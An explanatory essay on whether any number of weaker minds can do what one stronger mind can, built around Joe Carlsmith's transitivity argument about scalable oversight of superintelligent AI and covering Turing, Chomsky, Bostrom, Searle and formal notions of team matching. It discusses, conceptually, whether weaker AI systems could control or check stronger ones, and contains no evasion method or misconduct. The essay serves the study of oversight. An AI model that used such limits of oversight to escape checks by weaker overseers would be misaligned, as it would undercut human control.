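# Hard barriers between levels of intelligence: can enough weaker minds do what a stronger mind can do?

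## The two arguments and where they come from

A hard barrier between levels of intelligence is a task that a stronger agent can do but no number of weaker agents can, however long they have. People disagree about whether any such barriers exist. The case for them is mostly intuitive, since some tasks look out of reach for some minds no matter how many work on them. The case against them is a short argument from transitivity. If enough agents can always match one who is very slightly cleverer, then enough weak agents can match any agent through a series of small steps.

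Three cases illustrate the disagreement. Albert Einstein completed general relativity, the theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. Could any number of mice, given any amount of time, have come up with it? Almost everyone quickly says no.

The question is harder to answer if we replace the mice with eight-year-old children who never get any older, and general relativity with the work of a competent adult, such as designing a bridge or keeping a hospital's accounts. Children can talk, read, count, follow instructions and check each other's sums. A good deal of adult work can be divided into pieces that a child could manage, but it is much less clear that a child could work out how to divide it.

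The last case concerns two AI systems far more intelligent than any human, one of "IQ 1000" and one of "IQ 999". Most people probably lean towards thinking that enough copies of the slightly weaker system could do whatever the stronger one can, though neither system exists to test this intuition.

So intuition seems to follow the size of the gap. The trouble is that a large gap consists of small ones.

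### Carlsmith's passage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set the two intuitions against each other in October 2024, in an essay on how people might stay in control of superintelligent AI. Many plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on help from other AI systems. A critic can object that this is circular, because people would have to solve the safety problem before they had a trustworthy AI to help them. Carlsmith replied that the helpers need not be as capable as the system they help to control. People could run many copies of a weaker and safer system, give them more time, have them debate or divide up the work, and add human judges. Together, they might reach a quality of thinking that no single copy has. Much of the research known as scalable oversight aims at this, and Carlsmith called himself relatively optimistic about it.

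He then said it could fail if an AI of "IQ 1000" can do some tasks that no number of "IQ 999" systems can do, even with far more time and resources.

Carlsmith offered the transitivity argument against this worry. Suppose that enough agents of IQ 100, with enough time, can do anything that one agent of IQ 101 can do, that enough agents of IQ 101 can do anything that one agent of IQ 102 can do, and so on. After 900 such steps, enough agents of IQ 100 can do anything that an agent of IQ 1000 can do. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but accepts that the steps chain together has to believe that at some level X, an agent can do something that no number of agents just below X can do. Carlsmith wrote the gap as epsilon, the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity, and he asked whether so small a difference could matter so much.

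The one-point step was chosen only for convenience. If each step is a tenth of a point, the ladder has 9,000 steps, each one seems safer to assume, and a barrier at any one of them seems stranger.

Carlsmith immediately raised a counterexample. The reasoning doesn't depend on starting at IQ 100, so it also seems to imply that enough mice, with enough time, would invent general relativity, which struck him as wrong. He added that the thought experiment has to rule out some ways of succeeding, such as using the mice as parts of a computer, and he expected that somebody could find a reasonably principled way to do this.

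Evolution connects a mouse to Einstein by small steps, so a defender of hard barriers can't reject the argument by saying that no such steps exist. Mice and humans share an ancestor that lived some tens of millions of years ago, and every animal on the two lines of descent differed from its parents about as little as offspring usually do. The steps are even easier to see for the eight-year-olds, since roughly 3,650 days separate an eighth birthday from an eighteenth. It would be strange if a child woke up one morning able to do something that no number of children as able as she was the night before could have done.

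Three beliefs each look reasonable but cannot all be true: that each small step holds, that the small steps chain together, and that mice could never produce general relativity. Someone who rejects the first has to explain how a tiny difference can be decisive. Someone who rejects the second has to find a flaw in the logic, and whether there is one depends on the exact claim made at each step. Someone who rejects the third has to accept that mice could produce general relativity, given numbers and stretches of time too large for anyone's intuition to be a guide.

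Carlsmith chose none of these. He said he would not try to explore the question there, but he made two remarks about how much it matters in practice. First, even if a large team of IQ 999 systems cannot match the IQ 1000 system, the team may still be able to judge its output, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Second, even if enough weaker labour would do the job in principle, people may run out of labour or time long before they have enough. In December 2025 he marked the whole series of essays as almost entirely superseded by a newer one. The passage states the puzzle well, but only in passing, so it would be a mistake to cite it as Carlsmith's verdict for or against hard barriers.

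### Older statements

The idea that some minds could not match stronger ones, even with greater numbers or more time, is much older than this exchange. Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the imitation game as a test for thinking machines, compared minds to nuclear reactors, then called atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical.

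Turing gave no formula, but his image can be expressed as a sum. If each idea prompts r further ideas on average, one idea from outside leads to 1 + r + r² + … ideas, including itself. For r below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − r), which gives 2 ideas when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

The analogy appears to place mice below a hard barrier, but the physics could support either answer to the question of whether weaker minds can combine to cross it. If a thousand separate subcritical piles each receive one neutron, the reaction dies out in all of them. Bringing enough of the same material together produces a critical pile, because fewer neutrons escape. Turing was writing about single minds and did not ask whether many subcritical minds in conversation resemble the separate piles or the assembled one. He also counted the analogy among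 his "recitations tending to produce belief", not among convincing arguments.

The linguist Noam Chomsky has for decades defended something closer to a real barrier. In *What Can We Understand?* (2014), one of his Dewey Lectures, he returned to a distinction he had drawn in the 1970s between problems, which fall within a creature's cognitive capacities, and mysteries, which do not. He argues from biology that the inherited make-up that lets an animal develop in some ways also stops it from developing in others. What gives humans arms and legs, for example, also keeps them from growing wings. He expects our inherited make-up to limit thought in the same way, letting us entertain some hypotheses and excluding others.

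Chomsky's best-known example is a rat in a prime-number maze, where the way out is, for example, to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). In a lecture at the Vatican in January 2014, *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, he said that rats cannot run such mazes however much training they get, because they lack the concept. He cited no experiment and treated the claim as unsurprising. He also stressed that mysteries are relative to the organism. A mystery for rats may not be one for humans, and ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans cannot.

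Chomsky's point about training concerns time, and he did not discuss adding more rats. But his view extends naturally to that case. If no rat has the concept of a prime number, it is hard to see how a second rat would supply it. His reply to the physicist David Deutsch in the same lecture bears more directly on the question. Deutsch holds that progress has been potentially unbounded ever since people learned to search systematically for better explanations. Chomsky answered that something infinite can still have limits: English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. Similarly, an endless supply of mice might produce endless mouse thoughts without ever producing a theory of gravity. This shows that "any number" of minds need not eventually cover everything, but it leaves open whether real minds differ as English differs from Greek.

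Chomsky's examples also leave some room for doubt. He grants that humans can sometimes duplicate the navigation of ants and bees with sophisticated instruments, so a creature that lacks a capacity can still do the same task by other means. In the Dewey Lecture he allows for a different and much softer kind of limit, in which some ideas may be "too remote in some accessibility hierarchy" for us to actually reach, without being strictly inaccessible.

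The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge varied the speed of a mind instead. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than extra speed. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no, but gave no argument for it. He added that the answer might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before being sped up, so he placed the obstacle in how the mind is built.

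In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned such contrasts into three categories of superintelligence. The researcher Katja Grace summarised his chapter on them for a reading group that year in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that divide into parts they can work on in parallel. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, a difference Bostrom compares to the one between humans and other animals. In these terms, the dispute over hard barriers is about whether speed and numbers can always make up for quality.

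Bostrom's definitions do not settle whether enough weaker minds can do what a stronger mind can do. According to his book, as quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site, a collective superintelligence vastly outstrips any current cognitive system in overall performance across many very general domains. A collective could meet that standard and still fail at a particular task that a single better mind finds easy. Bostrom also argues that the three kinds of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", since each could eventually bring about the others. This supports the case against hard barriers only if a collective counts as doing a task when it builds a cleverer mind to do it.

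Grace added her own observation connecting the dog to the mice. A group can only work together on a task that splits into parts, and its members must spend effort communicating. A single fast mind has neither limitation. She therefore suggested that a comparable speed superintelligence can do anything a collective can do at least as well, except possibly where the group's members bring different knowledge and approaches. If she is right, Vinge's test is the easier one for the weaker mind to pass, so if a dog's mind sped up a million times would fail, a million ordinary dogs of the same kind would fail too.

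The essay *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon* has since brought the question to a wider audience in a more playful form. The question is whether 100 million crows, or enough average people, could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles proved in 1994 after mathematicians had failed for more than three centuries. The essay lists the usual replies about the average people. Some say that average people would only need more time. Others say that they lack the memory to hold the proof in their heads, but that perhaps a hundred of them together could. Others say that they lack some piece of mental machinery, so no reasonable number would be enough. Still others reject the comparison because intelligence does not lie along a single line.

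### What "IQ 1000" means

That last reply is worth considering, because the transitivity argument takes its ranking of intelligence levels from IQ, which gives it little support. An IQ test sets people a range of problems, typically in reasoning, vocabulary and memory, and compares each person's result with those of others the same age. Test-makers set the average at 100 and usually scale the scores so that one standard deviation, the common measure of spread, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. The score shows where a person ranks among other people, not an amount of anything, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have 40% more intelligence than someone with an IQ of 100. The crow essay fairly compares IQ to a horse race, where the finishing order shows which horse is faster but not how much power each horse has.

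The IQ scale stops being meaningful well before 1000. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. A score of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and the curve predicts about one such person in 10^784, which is too rare for any test to measure. The scale doesn't cover the other two cases, eight-year-olds and mice, either. Mice have no IQ scores, and people are scored relative to others of the same age, so the average eight-year-old and the average adult both have an IQ of 100.

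"IQ 1000" is therefore just a label for a place on an imagined ladder of agents, each a little more capable than the one below. The transitivity argument needs only such a ladder, provided the steps are small in some sense that matters, and numbering them doesn't guarantee that. A system labelled 1000 might be only slightly faster than one labelled 999, or it might be able to keep twice as much in mind at once. We can't tell whether the gap is small until someone specifies how the two systems differ.

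### Hard barriers and cost barriers

People who say that no number of weaker minds could do something often don't say whether they mean a hard barrier, as defined at the start, or a practical barrier, where weaker agents could do the task in principle but only with more agents or more time than will ever be available. Chomsky's claim about rats and training is about a hard barrier. The reply that no *reasonable* number of average people could prove Fermat's Last Theorem might be about either.

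The difference is easy to miss because the number of weaker agents needed can be enormous. Suppose the transitivity argument is correct, and two agents are always enough to replace one agent that is one IQ point above them. Replacing a single agent of IQ 1000 would then take 2^900 agents of IQ 100, or about 8 × 10^270, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The task would be impossible in practice, even though there would be no hard barrier at any level.

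But the total depends heavily on how many more agents each step down requires. If each step requires only 10% more, the total is about 2 × 10^37, which is still far too many to be practical. If each requires 1% more, the total is fewer than 8,000, about as many people as a mid-sized company employs. These rates are invented for illustration, and nothing suggests that the true rate would be the same at every step. But they show why an argument that proves only that some number of agents is enough can be correct and still have no practical use.

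Cost barriers also move. Nobody can hire a trillion mathematicians, but as Carlsmith noted, people can copy AI systems and run them faster, so a task that is too expensive for human teams may come within reach of machine ones. No fall in the price of labour will get anyone past a hard barrier. So before accepting that no number of weaker minds could do a particular thing, it makes sense to ask the following, roughly in this order:

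1. What would count as the weaker minds doing the task, and which ways of succeeding does the claim exclude?
2. Do the small steps on the ladder add up?
3. Can a very small difference in ability decide whether a task is possible at all?
4. If there is a threshold, which ability sets it, and where does it lie?
5. What happened when researchers tried it, with groups of people and with teams of AI models?
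6. Do the weaker minds have to do the task themselves, or only check the work of a stronger mind?

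## What counts as the weaker agents doing the task

If any method counts, mice with unlimited time could write out general relativity by running over a typewriter until they hit the right keys by chance. The claim that no number of mice could ever do it is therefore literally false, but for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Carlsmith wanted to exclude both blind luck and the use of mice as parts of a computer, but he gave no rule for doing so. Such a rule needs care, because one strict enough to exclude the mice may also exclude Einstein or a research institute.

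### Success by chance

The result about typing is known as the infinite monkey theorem. *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) works through a version with a 30-key keyboard, where each press is equally likely to hit any key, regardless of earlier presses. The chance, p, that L presses produce a given text of L characters is 1 in 30^L. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is.

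A short physics paper might have 20,000 characters. Typing it at random would take about 30^20,000 tries on average, or roughly 10^29,500. Adding typists only divides up the tries. Even with one typist for every atom in the observable universe, the exponent would fall by only about 80. Woodcock and Falletta imagined 200,000 chimpanzees each pressing one key a second until the heat death of the universe, which they put 10^100 years away. A single chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in its working life, but the whole population has only about a 6 in 10^15,043 chance of ever typing the children's book *Curious George*, which is about half as long as the physics paper. Random typing therefore faces no hard barrier, since it could produce the paper given unlimited time, but it needs far too many tries to be practical.

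Real animals would do worse, since the theorem assumes that the typist might press any key at any time. McKubre-Jordens and Wilson (2011), in *Infinity in computable probability*, point out that monkeys with a preference for the letter "a" are much more likely to type "banana". By the same reasoning, a monkey that never touches the letter "e" will never type a physics paper. When experimenters from the University of Plymouth left some monkeys with a keyboard in 2002, the monkeys damaged it and typed pages made up almost entirely of the letter S, according to *Simulating Keystroke and Computing the Theoretical Probability of Infinite Monkey Theorem* (2025). The argument from chance requires random letters, but it doesn't matter whether a mouse or a pair of dice produces them.

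Mice typing at random would not know when they had succeeded, which is a better objection to the method than the resources it would take. A text of 20,000 characters in a 30-symbol alphabet has 580,000 versions with exactly one wrong character, and each is as likely to turn up as the correct one. By the time the right paper appeared, the mice would probably have typed hundreds of thousands of these near misses. Most would contain a harmless misprint, but some would have a wrong sign in an equation. Only someone who already understood gravity could pick out the right one, and that person would be doing the part of the work that requires intelligence. So it seems fair to require the group to choose one answer and present it as its own, as Einstein had to.

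This requirement isn't enough when answers are easy to check. Suppose eight-year-olds learn to check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, where each line has to follow from earlier ones by a simple rule. They could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one. Eventually they would reach a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and recognize it as one, without having had any mathematical ideas.

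This differs from mathematics in the number of tries. EverMind AI's *Raven* (2026), a paper about getting AI agents to work together, shows that a blind search needs at least N queries to guarantee finding a target among N possible positions. The limit is the same for one agent as for a team with the same total number of queries, so a group that needs far fewer must know something about where to look. We can therefore require the weaker agents to succeed in far fewer tries than blind search would take. This still allows trial and error, since a chemist who tests 10,000 compounds has already used a great deal of knowledge to exclude all the others. The limit is also very generous. A group allowed 10^1,000 tries at the physics paper would have far more tries than the universe could supply, but still almost no chance of succeeding by luck.

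When a question has few possible answers, a guess is often right, so it helps to require reliability. EverMind AI defines a system as capable of a task if its chance of a correct result within a fixed budget is above some chosen level. A group that guesses has a 50% chance of getting one yes-or-no question right, but about a one in a million chance of getting 20 right in a row. A hard barrier should therefore be defined for a kind of task rather than for a single answer, which could be lucky.

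### A computer made of mice

The other shortcut relies on a discovery from the 1930s. Any program, however impressive its results, breaks down into very simple steps. At each step, the machine looks at a symbol and its own current state, finds the matching line in a list of rules, writes a symbol and moves on. Turing showed that a single machine of this kind, with one fixed list of rules, can run any program that another such machine can, as long as someone writes the program out for it as data. A computer that can do this is called universal. Faster computers finish sooner, but they can't compute anything that the slowest universal machine couldn't compute with unlimited time and memory.

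The machine can be made of people following instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a chess program that Turing wrote for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know how to play chess, or even that the instructions are related to chess. It also retells a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium, each doing a small calculation on binary numbers and passing the result to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

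If an AI system of "IQ 1000" is a program, then anyone with the program, enough paper and the patience to follow its rules can do whatever the system can do, only more slowly. In a note to the chapter *Forms of Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of such a machine, and perhaps even a gifted and docile chimpanzee could. He adds that the person would presumably still be unable to develop general relativity independently. Mice would need to learn less, because a mouse that had learned to press a lever unless two lights were both on would act as one logic gate, and a computer can be built entirely from gates of that type.

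The philosopher Ned Block made arrangements like this famous in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), where he used them to question the theory that having a mind is only a matter of having the right organisation. He imagined a human-like body whose head contains a crowd of little men. Each man follows a single rule, such as pressing a certain button and changing the card on the wall when the card reads G and a certain light comes on. Together they reproduce the behaviour of a particular person. Block then replaced the little men with the billion people of China, connected by radio. He thought there was good reason to doubt that such a system would feel anything, and so to doubt the theory.

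A billion people may be far too few. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the scheme would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, according to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987). The number is that large if every possible input needs its own entry in the table, because 100 million on-off signals can combine in about that many ways. If each person instead imitated one brain cell, the scheme would need about 86 billion people. In both versions, the objection is only about how many people the scheme needs.

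In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English for matching symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers that could have come from a native speaker. Searle says that he would still not understand Chinese, and he concludes that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

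The question of hard barriers doesn't depend on this dispute, because both sides agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Searle thinks nobody in the story does, while his critics think something other than the man does. On either view, the man supplies labour, but his own abilities don't explain the quality of the answers, which would be just as good if someone else followed the book. Likewise, a computer made of mice might produce general relativity, but only because someone had written a program capable of producing it.

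### Three possible rules

An exclusion rule has to capture this without also disqualifying ordinary cooperation. Block's paper describes a discouraging precedent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed that a creature capable of feeling pain cannot consist of parts that are each organised like a creature capable of feeling pain, so a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. Block called such stipulations ad hoc. If the rule applies only when all the parts are like that, it does not exclude his crowd-filled robot, which also has a mechanical body. Block thought that forbidding any such parts at all would not work either. Putnam's approach would be even less suitable here, because a rule against groups made up of minds would disqualify every team.

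One possible rule is that the agents must organise themselves. This would exclude mice acting as logic gates, because a human engineer would have to arrange them. But hardly anyone organises their own work from nothing. Nobody alive invented writing or long division, and the staff of a research institute inherit most of its ways of working. Einstein depended on a geometry of curved spaces that earlier mathematicians had developed, so a strict version of the rule would exclude him too. A looser version might allow help from others as long as they were no more able than the group. That would allow Einstein and the institute, but it would stop eight-year-olds from using the writing and arithmetic that adults had taught them, which would make comparing them with adults rather pointless.

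We might instead require that some agent in the group understand each step. The result then depends on what "understands" means. Searle's man understands each instruction, since the rules are in English, so his room passes if that is enough. If someone has to understand why each step helps, the room fails, as it should. Writing still passes, and so does a research institute, at least if somebody there can explain each part of the work. Long division is a harder case for this stricter test, because many people who divide correctly could not explain why they bring down the next digit, and it would be odd to say that a class of such children had not done the division.

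A still stricter version would require one agent to understand the whole solution. A hard barrier would then exist by definition wherever no single weaker agent could understand the answer, whatever many of them could do together. This requirement would also give strange results when applied to a single brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole in which each of a person's brain cells is conscious and none of them understands English, though the person does. Similarly, Einstein's brain cells would not count as having produced general relativity, because no single cell understood it.

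The third candidate, that the method must not contain the solution, is more promising but needs to be stated more clearly. It rules out a book with the answer in it. The program for a cleverer mind is a harder case, because it might contain nothing about gravity and still produce a theory of it when run. One way to decide is to imagine giving the instructions to clockwork, which can only follow rules. If the clockwork would complete the task, the instructions account for the success, however able the agents following them were.

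This test excludes the computer made of mice, Searle's room and Dneprov's stadium. It allows writing, because clockwork given an alphabet would not produce any ideas to write down. It also allows a research institute, whose rules about hiring and peer review would produce no discoveries without people who had ideas. Whether it allows long division depends on the task. Clockwork can divide, so children who follow the procedure they were taught have not shown that they could have worked out how to divide. But if they use long division while designing a bridge, the test allows it, because the procedure doesn't design the bridge.

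The test has one serious gap. Suppose an engineer writes a manual that breaks the design of one particular bridge into 5,000 sums and leaves the children only a few minor choices. The manual passes because clockwork could not make those choices, even though the engineer has done nearly all the thinking. Dividing up a job is often the hardest part, and it is the part eight-year-olds are least likely to manage. The outside help should therefore be general, like a textbook on bridges, and the agents should plan the particular job themselves. No rule perfectly separates textbooks from manuals, but most real cases are clearly one or the other.

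### Building a cleverer mind

The weaker agents could still write the program themselves. Suppose people of IQ 100 designed an AI system of IQ 1000, and the system then solved a problem. Whether the people count as having solved it is partly a matter of definition. The problem was within what Bostrom calls their indirect reach, but not necessarily within their direct reach, meaning what they could do without first creating a better mind.

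Bostrom argues that humanity already has the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, if we can eventually build one. On that measure there may be no hard barriers above the human level, and a group of IQ 999 systems would be even better placed to build one of IQ 1000. But he thinks it likely that humanity has less direct reach, because some problems that a superintelligence could solve would defeat any "ever-so-large collective of non-augmented humans". He expects these problems to have many interdependent parts, so that nobody can solve or check one part separately. As a comparison, he asks whether an office building full of hacks could produce a masterpiece equal to *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

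Bostrom's note on the person with an IQ of 85 weakens the impression that he believes in hard barriers. He says there that he is interested in what systems can achieve in practice, with finite memory and in reasonable time. A problem that is out of reach in that sense may just need too much memory or time. He also admits that he can describe such problems only in general terms.

Whether direct or indirect reach matters depends on why someone is asking. A government that wants a cure for a disease may not care whether its scientists find the cure or build a machine that does. But Carlsmith was interested in using weaker AI systems because they are easier to trust, and if they can do the job only by building a stronger system, people have to decide whether to trust that one. The dispute about whether greater numbers can make up for less ability also concerns direct reach, since in the indirect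 case the new mind's ability solves the problem. A hard barrier should therefore be a limit on direct reach.

Bostrom suggests that a group whose members became more and more closely integrated might eventually become a single large mind. A team that shares notes is still a team, but people with directly connected brains might not be, and there is no obvious point at which a group becomes a single mind.

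### Teaching, tools, lifespan and growth

Anyone who claims that a hard barrier exists should be generous to the weaker agents about everything except ability. If the mice failed only because they had no paper or died after two years, we would learn little about their minds from the failure. A fair way to do this is to give the weaker agents whatever the stronger agent had at the start.

The weaker agents may therefore be taught a great deal. Bostrom points out that even a small, isolated band of humans uses language and tools that a much larger population may have developed, and benefits from the work of all its ancestors. Einstein began with the physics and mathematics of his time, so the mice may have these too, with patient teachers, and the eight-year-olds may take an engineering degree. Teaching has limits, so allowing it does not make the claim of a barrier trivially false. Bostrom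 notes that chimpanzees and dolphins fall far short of humans in many abilities even after intensive training by people. But the lessons should end before the work begins, because a teacher who knew the answer could otherwise give it away gradually by praising each step in the right direction.

The same standard applies to tools. The weaker agents need paper, and they may use calculators or computers if the stronger agent has them too and the machines couldn't do the task by themselves.

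The agents should not die or grow tired of the problem, but a long life may help less than one would expect. Bostrom observes that a mind with limited memory must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns, and he is not sure that a human-like mind could work for thousands of years without going mad or falling into a rut. An immortal child would need good written records, which a mouse would be unable to keep.

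The weaker agents can have any advantage except growth in their basic capacities. If the eight-year-olds can grow up, they can do adult work in ten years, and there is no puzzle. If the mice can breed and evolve, their distant descendants might be as clever as Einstein, since his distant ancestors were also small mammals. So the children may acquire knowledge and skills, but the capacities that normally improve with age, such as how much they can hold in mind at once, must stay the same. Learning and growing up are hard to separate in real children, which makes the case somewhat artificial. The distinction is easier to make for AI systems. Copies of the IQ 999 system may keep notes and read one another's work, but they may not retrain themselves into a better system.

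### A claim worth arguing about

With these choices made, the claim that there is a hard barrier between two levels of intelligence becomes:

> There is a kind of task that one stronger agent can do reliably and no number of weaker agents can, however long they work. The weaker agents start with the same general knowledge and tools as the stronger one, but they have no plan for the particular task and nothing that could do it without them. They must choose their own answer and reach it in far fewer tries than blind search would take. They may learn, but they may not become more capable or create a more capable mind to do the task for them.

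Typing at random or running someone else's program would not refute this version, so it is not trivially false. The conditions do not make it trivially true either, because they allow a group to achieve much more than any of its members. For example, an aircraft company can meet all the conditions while designing an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone.

The three cases now depend on facts about the agents. Mice probably face a hard barrier, because they could not use the physics lessons or the paper. Whether eight-year-olds face one depends largely on whether they could learn to plan and divide up a job that no adult had planned for them. If the IQ 1000 system is only a little faster than the IQ 999 one, there is no barrier between them.

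## Whether the small steps add up

Each step in Carlsmith's argument compares a group of weaker agents with a single stronger one, which causes a problem when we combine the steps. Suppose five systems of IQ 999 can match one of IQ 1000. To go down another level, we need enough systems of IQ 998 to match all five working together, but the next step only covers matching one of them.

### Two kinds of matching

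A little notation shows where the gap is. Let T(x, n) be the set of tasks that n agents of level x can do together, with unlimited time and under the conditions set out above. Spare agents can stand aside, so a larger team can always do at least what a smaller one can. The symbol ⊆ means that one set lies entirely inside another. For a weaker level x and a stronger level y, a step on the ladder could mean either of these:

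Single-agent matching means that T(y, 1) ⊆ T(x, n) for some number n. Team matching means that for every number m there is some number n with T(y, m) ⊆ T(x, n).

Single-agent matching means that some number of weaker agents can do anything one stronger agent can do. Team matching means that, however many stronger agents work together, some number of weaker agents can do anything the team can. Carlsmith's wording describes single-agent matching.

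Team matching carries over from one step to the next, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that x team-matches y and that y team-matches z. Then for any team of m agents at level z:

Because y team-matches z, T(z, m) ⊆ T(y, k) for some k, and because x team-matches y, T(y, k) ⊆ T(x, n) for some n.

So T(z, m) lies inside T(x, n). Since m could be any number, x team-matches z. Repeating the proof covers a ladder of any finite length.

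The same proof fails for single-agent matching. The first step still gives T(z, 1) ⊆ T(y, k) for some k. But the next step needs T(y, k) ⊆ T(x, n), and single-agent matching only gives T(y, 1) ⊆ T(x, n), which is not enough unless k = 1.

Both definitions require one number of weaker agents that is enough for every task. A looser version would let the number vary, so that ten agents might be enough for one task and ten million for another. An opponent of hard barriers needs only the looser version, since a hard barrier exists only if there is a particular task that no number of weaker agents can do. Under this version, the steps still chain together if they are about teams, but not if they are about single agents.

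### No room at the bar

One reader of Carlsmith's essay responded in the comments with a weightlifting example. Enough four-year-olds can lift any weight that one five-year-old can. Enough five-year-olds can match a six-year-old, and so on, up to a group of national champions matching the world record holder. Yet no number of four-year-olds could lift the record holder's weight, because it is too small for fifty children to grip at once.

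Another reader showed that the argument becomes valid if each step means that enough weaker agents can eventually do anything that *some number* of stronger agents can do, which is team matching. This makes the mistake easier to see, because it is now in the premises about the children, which are false. Enough four-year-olds can always beat one five-year-old, but some number of five-year-olds can beat any number of four-year-olds.

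Some invented numbers make this more definite. Suppose that each level is 1.1 times as strong as the one below, and that only two people can hold the bar. If an agent of level 0 can lift a weight of 1, these are the most that agents of various levels can lift:

| Level | One agent | Two or more agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.42 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 3.90 |
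| 8 | 2.14 | 4.29 |
| 9 | 2.36 | 4.72 |

Two agents of level 0 can lift 2.00, more than any single agent up to level 7. They can't lift the 2.14 that one agent of level 8 can, and adding more agents doesn't help because there is only room for two. So there is a hard barrier between level 0 and level 8. But there is none between adjacent levels, because two agents of one level can always lift about 1.8 times as much as one agent of the next level up.

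The bar example therefore contains a hard barrier without the special level X that Carlsmith's argument demands, so the demand is mistaken.

A weaker requirement can still be met. If one agent at the top of a finite ladder can do a task that no number of agents at the bottom can do, then there is a lowest level at which some team can do it. That level is the cut-off, and no number of agents one level below it can do the task. For the weight of 2.14, the cut-off is level 1, because two agents of level 1 can lift 2.20, while agents of level 0 can lift only 2.00, however many there are. For the weight of 2.36, the cut-off is level 2. Every level above the bottom is the cut-off for some weights, so none of them is special.

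A tiny difference in strength also doesn't have dramatic effects at these cut-offs. Two level 1 agents can lift 10% more than two level 0 agents because each is 10% stronger. No number of level 0 agents can make up the 10%, but only because adding more agents no longer helps, which makes even a slight shortfall permanent.

Making the steps between levels smaller doesn't remove the barrier. If each level is only 1% stronger than the last, two agents can match one who is 69 levels above them but not one who is 70 above, which is again the first level where the lone agent is more than twice as strong as each of them. The barrier does move if more agents can fit at the bar. With ten places and the original 10% steps, agents of level 0 can match one of level 24 but not one of level 25.

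Such slight differences can add up to a very large one. Suppose that the largest project a group of children could plan grew a hundredfold between their eighth and eighteenth birthdays, or about 0.13% a day at a steady rate. No child would become able overnight to do alone what no number of children a day younger could do together, yet a project well within reach of one eighteen-year-old might be far beyond any number of eight-year-olds. Many more steps separate our small mammalian ancestors from Einstein. If the best that any number of animals could do improved by one part in a million per generation, it would be about 485 million times better after 20 million generations. These rates are made up, but they show that someone can accept that each generation was barely cleverer than its parents and still deny that any number of mice could produce general relativity.

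Real children could get around the lack of space by tying ropes to the bar and hauling it up over a beam. The argument still fails, since one coherent example is enough to show that its conclusion does not follow. But the ropes suggest caution about applying the example to minds. A barrier caused by lack of room lasts only until somebody finds a way to make room, and written notes may do that for thinking.

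Anyone who believes in a hard barrier therefore still has to explain why adding more minds to a mental task would stop helping. In the weightlifting example, team matching fails at every step because the bar has room for only two people. The reader who proposed that example suggested that people can't notice a connection between two parts of a problem unless both are in one person's head.

### The same puzzle about value

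Philosophers have argued over a puzzle of the same form about what makes life good. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are so superior in quality that people who know both kinds would not trade them for any quantity of a lower pleasure. But a series of pleasures, each only slightly worse than the one before, seems able to lead from a higher pleasure to a lower one. *Millian Superiorities* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2005) recounts Jesper Ryberg's argument that if there is a discontinuity between the two ends of such a series, one must set in somewhere along it. Carlsmith's demand for a special level follows the same reasoning.

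Whether Ryberg was right depends on what sort of discontinuity he meant. One object is *strongly superior* to another if a single one is better than any number of the other, and *weakly superior* if some number of them, perhaps a large number, is better than any number of the other. In *Value Superiority* (2015), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz contrast both relations with the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers. For any positive numbers x and y, some whole number n makes nx at least as large as y, so enough millimetres will cover any distance. Goods of type B have this property relative to goods of type A if, for any amount of A, some amount of B is at least as good. For example, someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen might change their mind if the Copenhagen holiday were long enough.

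If we replace amounts of goods with numbers of agents, the Archimedean property becomes team matching. Weak superiority corresponds to a failure of team matching, and strong superiority to a failure of single-agent matching.

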